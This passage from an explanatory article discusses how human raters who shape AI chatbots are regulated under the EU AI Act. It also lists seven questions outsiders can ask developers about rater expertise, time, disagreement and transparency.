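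The duty covers people who oversee a system in use, such as a bank employee who reviews refused loans, but not the raters who trained the system. For high-risk systems, which usually don't include ordinary chatbots, Article 10 also requires good practice in labelling training data, but it sets no qualifications for the labellers.

The gap could matter when a company adapts a general chatbot. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. An employer that turns a chatbot into a tool for sorting job applications would then be responsible for a system shaped by raters it probably can't identify.

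### Questions to ask about any pipeline

A customer, journalist or regulator doesn't need access to a model to ask sensible questions about its raters:

1. **Who rated which aspect of the answers?** "Experts reviewed the system" could mean that cardiologists checked advice about heart drugs, or that they rated its tone.
2. **How did the developer test the raters, and against whose labels?** Agreement with the company's researchers shows that raters apply the company's view. Catching known errors shows that they know the subject.
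3. **What could raters do when they didn't know?** They might have been able to skip the item, look it up or add a note. If they added notes, the developer should be able to explain how it used them.
4. **How long did they spend on each item?** A physician who gets 40 seconds may have to judge a long answer by its first paragraph.
5. **How many people judged each item separately, and what happened when they disagreed?** An average can hide a serious objection from one of them.
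6. **If an AI system did the rating, who wrote its instructions and who checked its verdicts?** The developer should also know which errors it missed.
7. **Could the ratings change a decision?** A panel's advice may be excellent and still have no effect on what the company releases.

Outsiders can answer many of these questions for InstructGPT and GDPval, but they mostly can't for the training of current chatbots. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is also unknown. Contracts with data suppliers often forbid customers from publishing the data they buy, and workers such as Katya can't provide the missing information if they don't know which company they are working for.

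Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy detailed instructions, raters are entitled to privacy, and candidates could prepare for a published screening test. But a developer could still publish summary figures for each subject, such as the number of raters, their qualifications, the median time per item and the share of planted errors they caught. It could write "Two pharmacists checked each answer about medicines, and together they caught 91% of 200 known errors" without revealing much confidential information, and a hospital choosing a chatbot could learn much more from that than from "reviewed by experts".
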